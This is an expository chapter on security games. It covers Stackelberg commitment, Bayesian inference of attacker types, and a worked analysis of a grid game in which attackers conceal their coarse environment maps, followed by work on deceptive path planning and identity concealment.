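# How a defender can infer an attacker's internal model from its behaviour and exploit it

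## Commitment, observation and inference in security games

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between an attacker, who chooses what to attack, and a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or sensors to protect every target. Textbook solutions usually assume that the attacker's preferences are known and its judgement is flawless. A real defender can't rely on either assumption, but often has a record of the attacker's past moves. The defender can try to use that record to estimate what the attacker wants, how it chooses and how coarsely it sees its surroundings, and then pick the defence that hurts this attacker most. An attacker who suspects this can try to leave a misleading record.

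This section draws on two bodies of theory. The first began with the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm moves first and the others react. Since about 2006, computer scientists have used the same idea to schedule patrols. The second is the theory of sequential decisions, which is also used in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and reward). It provides a way to describe attackers that move through an environment step by step.

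### Two depots and one guard

In this invented example, one guard protects two depots, A and B, but can stand at only one. Raiding an unguarded A is worth 2 to the attacker, raiding an unguarded B is worth 1, and raiding the guarded depot is worth nothing. The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so the game is *zero-sum*.

If the guard always stands at A, the attacker raids B and gains 1. If the guard always stands at B, the attacker raids A and gains 2. These are pure strategies, meaning single definite choices. The defender does better here with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Let $p$ be the probability that the guard is at A. The attacker then gains $2(1-p)$ on average from raiding A and $p$ from raiding B. The attacker will choose the larger, so the defender sets $p$ to make the larger as small as possible. This happens when the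 two are equal, at $p = 2/3$, where the attacker gains 2/3 on average from either raid.

Guarding A two times in three is the defender's maximin strategy, the strategy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. For a player with payoff $u_1$, mixed strategies $\sigma_1$ and an opponent with pure strategies $s_2$, it solves

$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{s_2} u_1(\sigma_1, s_2).$$

Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) describes a player who reasons this way as extremely conservative, since the player assumes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply. This pessimism is justified in zero-sum games, because John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the attacker can guarantee itself as much as the defender can limit it to. If the attacker raids A one time in three and B two times in three, it collects 2/3 on average wherever the guard stands. Neither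 side can improve on 2/3 unless the other plays badly.

### Why a defender might let itself be watched

The attacker might observe the depots for weeks before raiding. Commitment means fixing one's strategy in advance, so that the other side can observe it and respond, and a Stackelberg game is a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Exposure of this kind sounds like a handicap. Conitzer uses a small game to show how it can be an advantage (the leader's payoff comes first in each cell):

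| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both players move at once, the leader plays Up, because Up gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left and each player gets 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower's best reply is Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing Up 49% of the time and Down 51% of the time, the follower still slightly prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. As the split approaches 50–50, the leader's average approaches 2.5. Announcing the plan without being bound to it achieves nothing, because the leader would want to switch to Up at the last moment and the follower would expect it.

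The leader gains the extra half point only if the follower knows the probabilities but doesn't see the result of each draw before moving. If the follower did see it, each draw would amount to a pure commitment, and the leader's average payoff could not exceed 2, the payoff from the best pure commitment. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same argument about computer networks, where the defender randomly chooses which connections to monitor before each interaction and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the choice.

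In a zero-sum game commitment neither helps nor hurts, so the guard at the depots could publish the 2/3 without losing anything. Commitment can help when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, as when an attacker values publicity that does the defender little harm. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014), commitment cannot make the leader worse off, because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy from the simultaneous game. This assumes that an indifferent follower picks the option the leader likes best.

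This tie-breaking assumption matters because optimal commitments tend to leave the attacker exactly indifferent between targets. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang et al., 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards, in which the best commitment covers the targets with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The attacker's expected payoff is then exactly zero at every target, but the defender expects to lose 0.5 if the attacker picks the first target and about 4.7 if it picks the fourth. The usual defence is that the defender can change its probabilities slightly, here by covering the first target a little less, so that the attacker strictly prefers the target that is best for the defender. This works if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs to within that small margin.

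A police force signs no contract with its attackers, so its commitment needs another source of credibility. The standard one, set out in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is reputation. An attacker who watches for long enough learns the defender's frequencies, and a defender who keeps to them becomes known for them. This fails if nobody is watching. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) restricts the Stackelberg solution to attackers who carry out surveillance, and Korzhyk and colleagues point out that some attackers will not bother, especially where the officers are undercover. They also prove that if any guard who can cover a given set of targets can also cover any smaller part of it, every optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. The defender then need not know whether the attacker is watching.

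In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began the study of how to compute such commitments. For each possible reply by the follower, their method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that reply optimal for the follower. It then keeps the best of these mixtures. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, when the leader does not know which of several kinds of follower it faces.

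Airport police face that harder problem. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has randomised checkpoints on the roads into the airport since August 2007. Its model allows for different adversaries, from serious terrorists to petty criminals, each with its own payoffs and prior probability. Scheduling programs for the US Federal Air Marshals and the Coast Guard followed.

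All these programs need the attacker's payoffs as input. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in the Stackelberg model the defender must know these payoffs to compute its own probabilities, whereas the attacker only has to observe those probabilities. ARMOR takes both the payoffs and the probabilities of the attacker types as given. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, instead start with no information about the attacker's priorities and learn them from its responses to randomised deployments.

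### Attackers that move

A raid on a depot is a single choice. An intruder in a computer network makes many choices, and each one changes what is possible next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it, it consists of

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions,
- a probability for each next state, given the current state and action,
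- a reward for each transition,
- a discount factor below 1, which shrinks later rewards, and
- a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Garrido-Merchán works through a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to keep stepping right, which is worth about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left-hand one. An observer sees only the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions: left cell, step right, still the left cell, step right, middle cell. The observer has to infer the reward from this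 trajectory, but in this corridor any positive reward at the right-hand end would have produced the same steps.

A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent strategy may depend on everything observed so far. A lone agent that can see the whole state can do as well with a stationary strategy as with any other, but one that cannot see the whole state can benefit from memory, because earlier observations carry information about what is hidden. *CSLE* (2026), which presents a platform for automated network defence, therefore defines the strategies of both defender and attacker as functions from histories to probabilities over actions. For a defender, the hidden information may be about the attacker. A guard who settles at depot A after three raids in a row there is using a history-dependent strategy, even though nothing about the depots has changed.

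### Observe, infer, respond

Suppose now that some attackers work from a map that leaves out depot B. An attacker of this blind type raids A whatever the guard does. An attacker type is the hidden fact about the attacker that the defender tries to infer, and in this version of the illustration there are two, blind and sighted. The defender's average loss per raid depends on the type and on the guard's strategy:

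| | Blind attacker | Sighted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A with probability 2/3** | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Always guard A** | 0 | 1 |

A belief is the defender's probability distribution over attacker types. Write $b$ for the probability of the blind type. Always guarding A costs $1-b$ on average, which is less than 2/3 only when $b$ exceeds 1/3. A compromise does not help. For any $p$ between 2/3 and 1 the expected loss is

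$$2b(1-p) + (1-b)p = 2b + (1-3b)p,$$

a straight line in $p$, so the best choice lies at one end or the other and jumps between them at $b = 1/3$. (Below $p = 2/3$ the sighted attacker turns to A as well, and the loss only grows.) Always guarding A is a case of exploiting a model, that is, choosing the response that does best if the inferred model of the opponent is right.

To get that far the defender takes three steps. It observes, which here means keeping a list of raids. It infers, by turning the list into a belief. Then it responds, by setting $p$. The usual tool for the middle step is Bayes' rule. After seeing action $a$, the defender revises its belief $\beta$ in each type $\theta$ to

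$$\beta'(\theta) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,\beta(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,\beta(\theta')}.$$

Suppose the defender initially puts the probability that the attacker is blind at 1/5, and assumes that a sighted attacker raids A one time in three, as in the attacker's own guarantee above. A blind attacker always raids A, so one raid on B would reduce that probability to zero. One raid on A raises it to 3/7, which is past the threshold, so the guard should stay at A from then on.

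The weakest part of this calculation is the one-in-three frequency assumed for the sighted attacker. While the guard plays 2/3, both depots are worth the same to that attacker, so it can raid A every time without reducing its expected payoff, be mistaken for a blind attacker, and raid B once the guard has settled. The defender would then apply Bayes' rule correctly but reach the wrong conclusion, because it assumed the wrong behaviour for the sighted type.

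When the defender believes the attacker is blind with probability 1/3, it expects to lose 2/3 per raid if it cannot tell the types apart. If it could tell them apart, it would lose nothing to a blind attacker and 2/3 to the other type, for an average of 4/9. Perfect inference therefore reduces the expected loss by 2/9 per raid, and by less at any other belief.

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every action under every type, including the foolish actions. A perfectly rational attacker never takes the worse of two options, so one blunder would rule out the correct type for good. Quantal response is noisy choice in which better options are chosen more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scaled value:

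$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}}.$$

Here $u(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the attacker and $\lambda$ is the attacker's precision. If the guard is at A 80% of the time, A is worth 0.4 to a sighted attacker and B is worth 0.8. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker chooses each target half the time. It raids B about 60% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 88% at $\lambda = 5$, and approaches perfect rationality as $\lambda$ grows. *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) argues that security games had to move in this direction after the first deployments, because perfect rationality describes human adversaries poorly. Sinha and colleagues give a looser variant, which scores each target by its attractiveness minus a penalty for how heavily it is guarded, and estimates both from data.

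The probabilities in the formula depend only on the product $\lambda u(a)$, so doubling all the payoffs and halving the precision leaves them unchanged. A defender who sees only an attacker's choices therefore cannot tell strong preferences and careless choices from weaker preferences and more careful choices.

### What there is to infer

In the depot example, the defender couldn't see the raider's representation, the simplified internal map of its environment that limits the strategies it can use. Such a map can also merge places instead of omitting them, as in the grid game of *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), where the defender watches the attacker move before choosing a barrier. Most security research has instead studied payoffs, or what each outcome is worth to the attacker. A narrower question is which goal the attacker has, meaning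 the particular place or state it is trying to reach. The defender may need to guess this while the attacker is still on the way. A defender may also want to know the attacker's learning rule, which is how it changes its behaviour after seeing the results of earlier attempts.

Four different explanations can fit an attacker that has raided A five times in a row. Its map may lack B. It may know of B but have no use for what is stored there. It may have orders to destroy A in particular. Or it may have found A unguarded on the first night and kept repeating what worked. If the guard stays at A permanently, the first three kinds of attacker will keep raiding A and failing, but the fourth will try B after enough failures, and the defender will lose 1 each time it does. If the defender moves the stock from A to B, the attacker that had no use for B's old contents will have a reason to go there,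 while the one whose map lacks B will still go to A.

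## A solved game in which the attacker's map is the secret

An attacker whose map leaves out a depot never goes there, but one whose map merges several places can still pass through all of them. It has to treat those places alike, though, and a defender who knows which ones are merged can exploit that. The engineers Yue Guan, Dipankar Maity and Panagiotis Tsiotras solve a small game built on this idea in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (September 2025). The defender tries to infer the attacker's map from its movements, then puts a barrier where an attacker using that map would cope worst. The attacker expects this and chooses its movements accordingly.

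### The grid, the map and the barrier

The game takes place on a finite grid. At each step the attacker tries to move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if a wall is in the way. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every step outside it. The discount factor is $\beta$.

The attacker receives one of several representations at random before the first move. Each divides the grid into superstates, groups of cells that it treats as one. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras use quadtrees, which divide a square into four smaller squares and then divide some of those again, so a representation can be fine in one part of the grid and coarse in another. Their method also works for any other division.

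The map restricts the attacker through the same-action constraint: the attacker must use one distribution over actions throughout a superstate. If cells $s$ and $s'$ lie in the same superstate of the map belonging to type $\theta$, then

$$\pi^\theta(a \mid s) = \pi^\theta(a \mid s') \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The attacker can still see exactly where it is. The idea is that it decides region by region because deciding afresh in every cell would take too much attention or computing power. Card-playing programs work under the same restriction when they group similar hands and play them all alike. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) notes that a poor grouping makes these programs easier to exploit.

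Play has two phases. During the approach, the attacker moves for $T$ steps while the defender only watches. At time $T$ the defender picks one barrier from a short list, none of which may seal off the goal completely. The attacker sees the barrier and makes its final run to the goal. It may choose new action distributions for this run, but still only one per superstate.

Both sides know the grid, the goal, the barriers, the candidate maps and the prior probability of each map. The only secret is which map the attacker has. The attacker tries to maximise its expected payoff, and the defender tries to minimise the attacker's expected payoff averaged over the maps it considers possible. The attacker commits to a strategy for each map, and the defender responds knowing those strategies. This makes the attacker the leader, a role the defender usually has in security games.

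### Why a coarse map is a weakness

Suppose a superstate contains two cells side by side, with an exit to the right of the right-hand cell. An attacker that enters at the left can always go right and leave in two steps, so its coarse map doesn't slow it down.

Now suppose the defender closes that exit, so that the only way out is upwards from the right-hand cell. The attacker needs to go right in one cell and up in the other, and the same-action constraint forbids that. If it always goes right, it pushes against the barrier for ever. If it always goes up, it never gets past the wall above the left-hand cell. So it has to randomise. If it goes right with probability $p$ and up otherwise, it needs on average

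$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

steps. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which takes four steps on average. An attacker with a finer map would still need two.

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras build their example from two maps with opposite weaknesses. A *goal-coarse* attacker (their type 1) has a fine map near the start and large blocks around the goal. A *start-coarse* attacker (their type 2) has a fine map around the goal and large blocks near the start, where there are obstacles. The defender has to choose between two barriers before it can be sure which attacker it faces. Barrier 1 is better against a goal-coarse attacker, which has to randomise its way through the blocks around the goal and can wander for a long time if it is unlucky. A start-coarse attacker has little trouble with barrier 1, because it can travel in straight lines until it reaches the finely mapped area and then steer round the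 obstruction. Barrier 2 is better against a start-coarse attacker, because it forces that attacker to randomise, but it leaves a goal-coarse one a straight path to the goal.

### Solving the final run

To compare barriers, the defender must know how each type of attacker would fare with each one in place, so the solution works backward from the attacker's problem after the barrier is up. At that point the defender has no more moves, and the attacker faces a Markov decision process with one extra constraint.

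Without that constraint there is a standard way to solve it. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the attacker is in cell $s$ and takes action $a$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \nu(s,a) = \mu(s) + \beta \sum_{s',a'} f(s \mid s',a')\, \nu(s',a') \ \text{ for all } s,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\mu$ is the distribution over starting cells and $f$ gives the probability of each next cell. The equality balances visits: the attacker can be in a cell only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Everything is linear in $\nu$, so an ordinary linear program finds the best plan. Dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by the total for the cell, $d(s) = \sum_a \nu(s,a)$, gives back the probability of each action.

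The same-action constraint makes these ratios equal for all cells in a superstate. After multiplying out the fractions, it reads

$$\nu(s,a)\, d(s') = \nu(s',a)\, d(s).$$

Each side is a product of two unknowns, which makes the program *bilinear*. Bilinear programs are much harder to solve than linear ones because a solver can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a better plan exists. The same difficulty arises outside this game. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that when an agent has no memory and cannot tell certain states apart, its best strategy solves a problem with a linear objective and polynomial constraints. The degree of those constraints depends on how much is hidden from the agent. The attacker here can tell the cells apart but has to act as if it could not, so its problem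 has the same form.

The constraint also makes the best plan depend on where the attacker starts. In the two-cell example, if the attacker starts in the left-hand cell with probability $m$ and in the right-hand cell otherwise, it needs $m/p + 1/(1-p)$ steps on average. The best $p$ is then $\sqrt{m}/(1+\sqrt{m})$, which is 1/2 if the attacker always starts on the left and 1/3 if it starts there a quarter of the time. An attacker with a fine map would make the same moves in either case. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras therefore solve the final run separately for every map, every barrier and every cell where the approach might end. This gives the attacker slightly more freedom than their formal definition of its strategies, which allows only one distribution per superstate and barrier, regardless of where the run begins. The result is a table of values $V^\theta_{\omega,s}$, each the expected payoff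 of a type-$\theta$ attacker that starts its run from cell $s$ with barrier $\omega$ in place.

### Solving the approach

During the approach, the defender uses Bayes' rule after every move to update $b^\theta_t$, its belief after $t$ moves that the attacker is of type $\theta$. The probability of the latest action under that type is $\pi^\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The chance that a given action leads to a given cell is the same for every map, so it cancels out. After $T$ steps, the belief in a type is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each action in the trajectory under that type. The defender can compute this because the attacker has committed to the strategies $\pi^\theta$, so it avoids the mistake that the sighted raider exploited in the depot example, where the defender assumed the wrong behaviour for one type. If this defender's belief in a type is 26%,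 then 26% of the attackers that behave this way are of that type, although the attacker can still make the belief uninformative.

At time $T$ the defender solves

$$\min_{\sigma} \sum_{\omega} \sigma(\omega) \sum_{\theta} b^\theta_T\, V^\theta_{\omega, s_T},$$

where $\sigma(\omega)$ is the probability of choosing barrier $\omega$. It picks whichever barrier gives the attacker the lowest average payoff, and has no reason to randomise unless two barriers tie. Equation 18 of the paper prints "argmax" for this choice. That is a misprint for "argmin", since the paper's definition of equilibrium and its worked example both have the defender minimising.

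The attacker's problem looks harder, because its strategy affects its payoff both by moving it around the grid and by changing the defender's belief. Computing that belief also requires a division. A change of variables fixes this. Let $z^\theta_h(a)$ be the discounted joint probability that the attacker has map $\theta$, that history $h$ occurs and that the attacker then takes action $a$. This quantity, the history-action occupation measure, combines the prior, the strategy and the belief. Multiplying every entry in the belief by a positive constant multiplies the value of the game by the same constant, so the entries don't need to add up to one and the division can be dropped.

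If any type could use any strategy, the attacker's problem would then be

$$\max_{z \ge 0,\; \ell} \; \sum_{t<T} \sum_{h_t} \sum_{\theta, a} r(s_t,a)\, z^\theta_{h_t}(a) \;+\; \sum_{h_T} \ell_{h_T}$$

subject to

$$\sum_a z^\theta_{h_0}(a) = b^\theta_0, \qquad \sum_a z^\theta_{h_t}(a) = \beta f(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, z^\theta_{h_{t-1}}(a_{t-1}),$$

$$\ell_{h_T} \le \sum_\theta z^\theta_{h_T} V^\theta_{\omega, s_T} \quad \text{for every barrier } \omega.$$

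Here $z^\theta_{h_T}$ is the discounted probability of reaching the end of the approach by history $h_T$ with map $\theta$. The equalities pass probability down the tree of possible histories. The inequality represents the defender's reply. It prevents $\ell$ from exceeding what the attacker would get under any barrier, so maximising $\ell$ raises it to the value under the barrier that is worst for the attacker. The attacker can therefore plan its movements and predict the defender's response by solving a single linear program. Similar linear programs already existed for zero-sum games in which one player has private information. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) gives one whose solution depends only on the current state and the informed player's own past actions.

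The maps spoil the linearity again. For any two histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in the same superstate, the same-action constraint requires

$$z^\theta_h(a) \sum_{a'} z^\theta_{h'}(a') = z^\theta_{h'}(a) \sum_{a'} z^\theta_h(a').$$

In the earlier models, a player's type was typically its goal or some hidden state, which affected what the player wanted but not what it could do. A map also limits the available strategies, and Guan, Maity and Tsiotras identify this as the source of the extra difficulty. The size of the game tree is another problem, because with four actions the number of histories quadruples at each step. An approach of six steps has 4,096 complete histories, and one of ten steps has more than a million.

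The solution is a weak form of what the paper calls a perfect Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. The attacker commits to the best strategy given how the defender will respond, the defender responds as well as it can given its belief, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule. "Weak" means these conditions hold only for histories that can occur under the chosen strategies. If the defender sees a path that no attacker type should take, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the theory doesn't specify which barrier to build. A quantal-response model of the attacker would avoid this because it gives every path some probability.

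### The worked example

In the published example, the approach lasts six steps and the two maps are equally likely. A start-coarse attacker always follows the same route, which goes up at a junction called Point A. A goal-coarse attacker goes up there with probability 0.358 and right with probability 0.642. Its fine map of the starting area lets it manage either route, whereas a start-coarse attacker could not easily go right because it would have to randomise its way through the obstacles.

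The expected payoffs from the final run are:

| Route seen | Attacker's map | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | goal-coarse | −0.670 | 0.321 |
| **Right** | start-coarse | 0.109 | −0.033 |
| **Up** | goal-coarse | −0.800 | 0.093 |
| **Up** | start-coarse | 0.095 | −0.225 |

These numbers are easier to read as distances. The approach carries a total penalty of 0.530, which equals six steps at 0.1 each with a discount factor of 0.95. At this discount, a run of exactly $n$ steps to the goal is worth $3(0.95)^n - 2$. The 0.321 in the table is therefore the value of a straight run of five steps, and −0.670 is about the value of a run of 16. Choosing the right barrier against a goal-coarse attacker on the Right route thus adds the equivalent of 11 steps to its run. A start-coarse attacker on the Up route loses less, going from seven steps to the equivalent of about ten.

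If the defender sees the attacker go Right, it knows that the map is goal-coarse and builds barrier 1. If it sees the attacker go Up, Bayes' rule gives the goal-coarse map a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.358}{0.5 \times 0.358 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.264,$$

and the start-coarse map 0.736. The attacker's average payoff is then

$$0.264 \times (-0.800) + 0.736 \times 0.095 = -0.141$$

with barrier 1, and

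$$0.264 \times 0.093 + 0.736 \times (-0.225) = -0.141$$

with barrier 2. The defender has no reason to prefer either, and in the published solution it picks each half the time.

The value 0.358 comes from this tie. Let $q$ be the defender's belief that the attacker is goal-coarse, after seeing Up, at which the two barriers are equally good. Setting the two averages equal gives $0.893\,q = 0.320\,(1-q)$, so $q = 0.264$. To produce that belief from an even prior, a goal-coarse attacker must go Up with probability $0.320/0.893 = 0.358$. If it went Up more often, the defender would respond to Up with barrier 1. If it went Up less often, the defender would respond with barrier 2, but the attacker would reveal its type more often than it needs to.

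### What concealment is worth

If the defender knew the map from the start, it would always build the correct barrier. A goal-coarse attacker would go Right and get −0.670 from the final run, and a start-coarse attacker would go Up and get −0.225. Including the approach, the attacker's average payoff is −0.978. Keeping the map secret raises that average to −0.841, which Guan, Maity and Tsiotras report as a 14% improvement. The approach lowers the payoff by the same amount in both cases, and without it the improvement is 30.5%.

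The 30.5% figure is more reliable than the 14%. The totals behind the 14% include the discounted cost of the approach but count the final run's payoff as if the run began immediately. Applying six steps of discounting to that payoff too lowers the improvement to about 12%.

Both types of attacker do better when the defender doesn't know their map, but the start-coarse type gains more, even though it takes the same route it would have taken anyway. When the defender chooses between the barriers at random after Up, a goal-coarse attacker averages −0.557 in the final run, which is 0.113 better than if the defender knew its map. A start-coarse attacker does 0.160 better, because the defender now builds the wrong barrier against it half the time.

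Partial imitation is better for the attacker than complete imitation. If goal-coarse attackers always went Up, the defender would learn nothing from the route, so it would keep its even prior and build barrier 1. The attacker would then average −0.353 in the final run, compared with −0.311 when goal-coarse attackers go Up 35.8% of the time. The paper calls this purposeful concealment, meaning that the attacker hides its map only as far as hiding improves its payoff.

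Inference helps the defender much less when the attacker conceals its map. A defender who ignored the route and always built barrier 1 would hold the attacker to an average of −0.288, assuming that each type kept to the route it takes when its map is known. Knowing the map would lower this average by 0.160, to −0.448, whereas watching an attacker that conceals its map lowers it by only 0.023, about a seventh as much. The true benefit of watching may be larger, because an attacker that was sure of barrier 1 might find a better route than either of these two.

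The prior matters a lot. If the prior probability of the goal-coarse map is $b$, the attacker can bring the defender to the tie by going Up with probability $0.358\,(1-b)/b$. The first four columns of the table below follow the cases solved in the paper, and the average payoffs for the final run come from the values given earlier.

| Prior for goal-coarse | It goes Up with probability | Belief in goal-coarse after Up | Reply to Up | Average if map known | Average if map secret |
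|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | barrier 2 | −0.314 | −0.161 |
| 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.264 | either | −0.448 | −0.311 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.264 | either | −0.581 | −0.526 |

When goal-coarse attackers are common, only a few of them can go Up before the defender becomes suspicious of that route, so secrecy is worth little. (The paper calls the alternative to Up "Down" in this case, apparently a slip for "Right".) When they are rare, they can all go Up. At a prior of 0.2, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.43, so the belief stays at 0.2 and the defender always builds barrier 2. To reach the tie, start-coarse attackers would sometimes have to leave the Up route and risk getting stuck among the obstacles. If both types keep to these routes, secrecy is worth most, about 0.20, when the prior is itself 0.264.

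### Conditions behind the result

The result depends on the attacker's commitment to its strategy. Against an even mixture of barriers, a goal-coarse attacker would average −0.354 by going Up, compared with the −0.670 it gets by going Right. If it were free to reconsider at Point A, it would go Up every time. It avoids this because the defender responds to the whole strategy and would switch to barrier 1.

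The program maximises the average over both maps, which the paper presents as equivalent to each type doing the best it can for itself. That would be true if the defender's reply were fixed, but the reply depends on what both types do. A goal-coarse attacker could make the defender always choose barrier 2 after Up by going Up very slightly less often. The goal-coarse attacker would gain 0.160, and the start-coarse attacker would lose the same amount. The published strategy therefore suits an organisation that must fix its plans before it knows which map its agent will have, such as one that sends out many machines with different sensors. It is less convincing as a prediction about a lone intruder who knows its own map and cares only about its own success.

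The numbers come from one grid with two maps and two barriers, and the authors chose the maps and barriers so that each barrier would suit one map. The results show that concealment can be worthwhile, but give little indication of how often it would be on other terrain. The most demanding assumption is that the defender knows every map the attacker might be using, down to the boundaries of each superstate, and the correct probability of each map. If the true map is missing from the list, the defender's probabilities still add up to one, so all of its belief goes to maps the attacker does not have. The authors leave the automatic generation of plausible maps and priors to future work, along with games in which both sides have private maps.

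### When the secret is a goal or an identity

Most research on concealment through movement has studied how an attacker can hide its destination. This is usually called deceptive path planning, which means finding a route that keeps an observer from guessing the goal. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) solves a version with two possible goals. The attacker moves through a network, and at every step the defender irrevocably commits resources to one of the goals. The attacker wants to reach its true goal with as few resources there as possible. If the defender knew the goal, it would send everything there, and the attacker would face resources equal to the length of the shortest path.

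The defender's best rule turns out to be simple. Let $c_t$ be the closest that the attacker has come so far to the goal with the higher prior probability, and let $w$ be the length of its latest step. The defender sends resources to that goal with probability

$$\frac{c_{t-1} - c_t}{w}$$

and otherwise to the other goal. A step of length 2 that brings the attacker 1 unit closer than ever before draws resources to the likelier goal with probability 1/2. A step that makes no new progress draws none. Along any route that ends at the likelier goal without visiting the other one, the expected total is exactly the length of the shortest path. An attacker bound for the likelier goal therefore gains nothing from deception, however elaborate its route.

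An attacker bound for the likelier goal also takes part in the deception. Since a detour leaves it no worse off on average, it can follow the route to the other goal for part of the way, which helps to hide an attacker that is bound there. If the priors are $b_1$ and $b_2$, with $b_1$ the larger, it stays on the shared route with probability $b_2/b_1$. A defender who sees the attacker stay on that route then considers the two goals equally likely. On a 10 × 10 grid with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of staying is 2/3. As in the game of maps, one type randomises to make the defender indifferent, and another type benefits. The goal game is easier to solve, however, because the attacker can use the same routes whatever its goal. Rostobaya and colleagues can construct the equilibrium directly on any network where the attacker can reach both goals from everywhere, whereas the same-action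 constraint in the game of maps leads to a bilinear program on a tree of histories.

On the 10 × 10 grid, the equilibrium defender placed 11.4 units on the true goal on average. A defender who used a standard inference model, which assumes that people tend to take efficient routes to their goals, placed 11. The experiments also included 200 random 20 × 20 grids at each of several obstacle densities, up to 40%. Against the equilibrium defender, routes that kept both goals plausible worked better than routes that headed for the false goal, and the equilibrium routes beat both. Adding obstacles reduced the average value of deception but made it vary more from grid to grid. From some starting positions, the attacker's best plan was to go straight to the true goal.

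The defender can also be the side with the secret. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) study a defender who alone knows which of several sites is valuable. The attacker has to guess from where the defender sends resources. In their example on a 4 × 4 grid, the attacker initially gives one site a probability of 0.2 of being the valuable one. The defender sends resources there 71% of the time if it is valuable and 16% of the time if it is a decoy. Seeing resources arrive raises the attacker's belief to 0.53, which makes both directions equally attractive when the attacker later reaches the fork between the two sites. The secret improves the defender's result by 19%, from −20.6 to −16.68. Because nothing restricts the defender's strategies, the same change of variables as in the game of maps produces a linear program, but in the worst case its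 size still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

A different approach is to make concealment itself the objective. In *Identity Concealment Games* (2021) a hostile player has to complete a task while behaving like an "average player", a model of how harmless players usually act. The measure of exposure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over trajectories,

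$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \log \frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)},$$

where $P$ describes the hostile player and $Q$ the average one. It is the expected strength of the evidence that an observer collects against the hostile player. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so exposure accumulates step by step like any other cost, and the game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

Minimising this measure on the grid with two maps would lead to a quite different strategy. A start-coarse attacker never goes Right at Point A, so a goal-coarse attacker that went Right even occasionally would have infinite divergence from it. Only going Up every time would reduce the divergence to zero. As shown above, that would leave the attacker with an average of −0.353 in the final run when −0.311 was available. Minimising the divergence makes sense if detection ends the attack, as it might for an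 intruder posing as an ordinary user of a server. If the defender can only choose a barrier, an attacker can tolerate being recognised some of the time.

All these games are solved for a single encounter. An attacker that kept the same map over many encounters would reveal it for good the first time it went Right. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated encounters in which the attacker concealed its destination. The observer was a neural network that saw roughly the first half of each trajectory, predicted which of five goals the attacker was heading for, and was then trained on the right answer. Established deceptive routes worked well at first, because the network had trained only on honest ones, but they lost their effect over 400 encounters. An attacker that adjusted its route after each encounter also fell behind,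 because it was always responding to the observer's previous predictions. The most durable method planned ahead for how the observer would learn. It kept the observer's confidence in the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. When simulated pirates used the observer's predictions to chase the attacker, this method led to the fewest captures, but even its capture rate rose as the observer gained experience.

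## Why the defender needs memory, and who commits first

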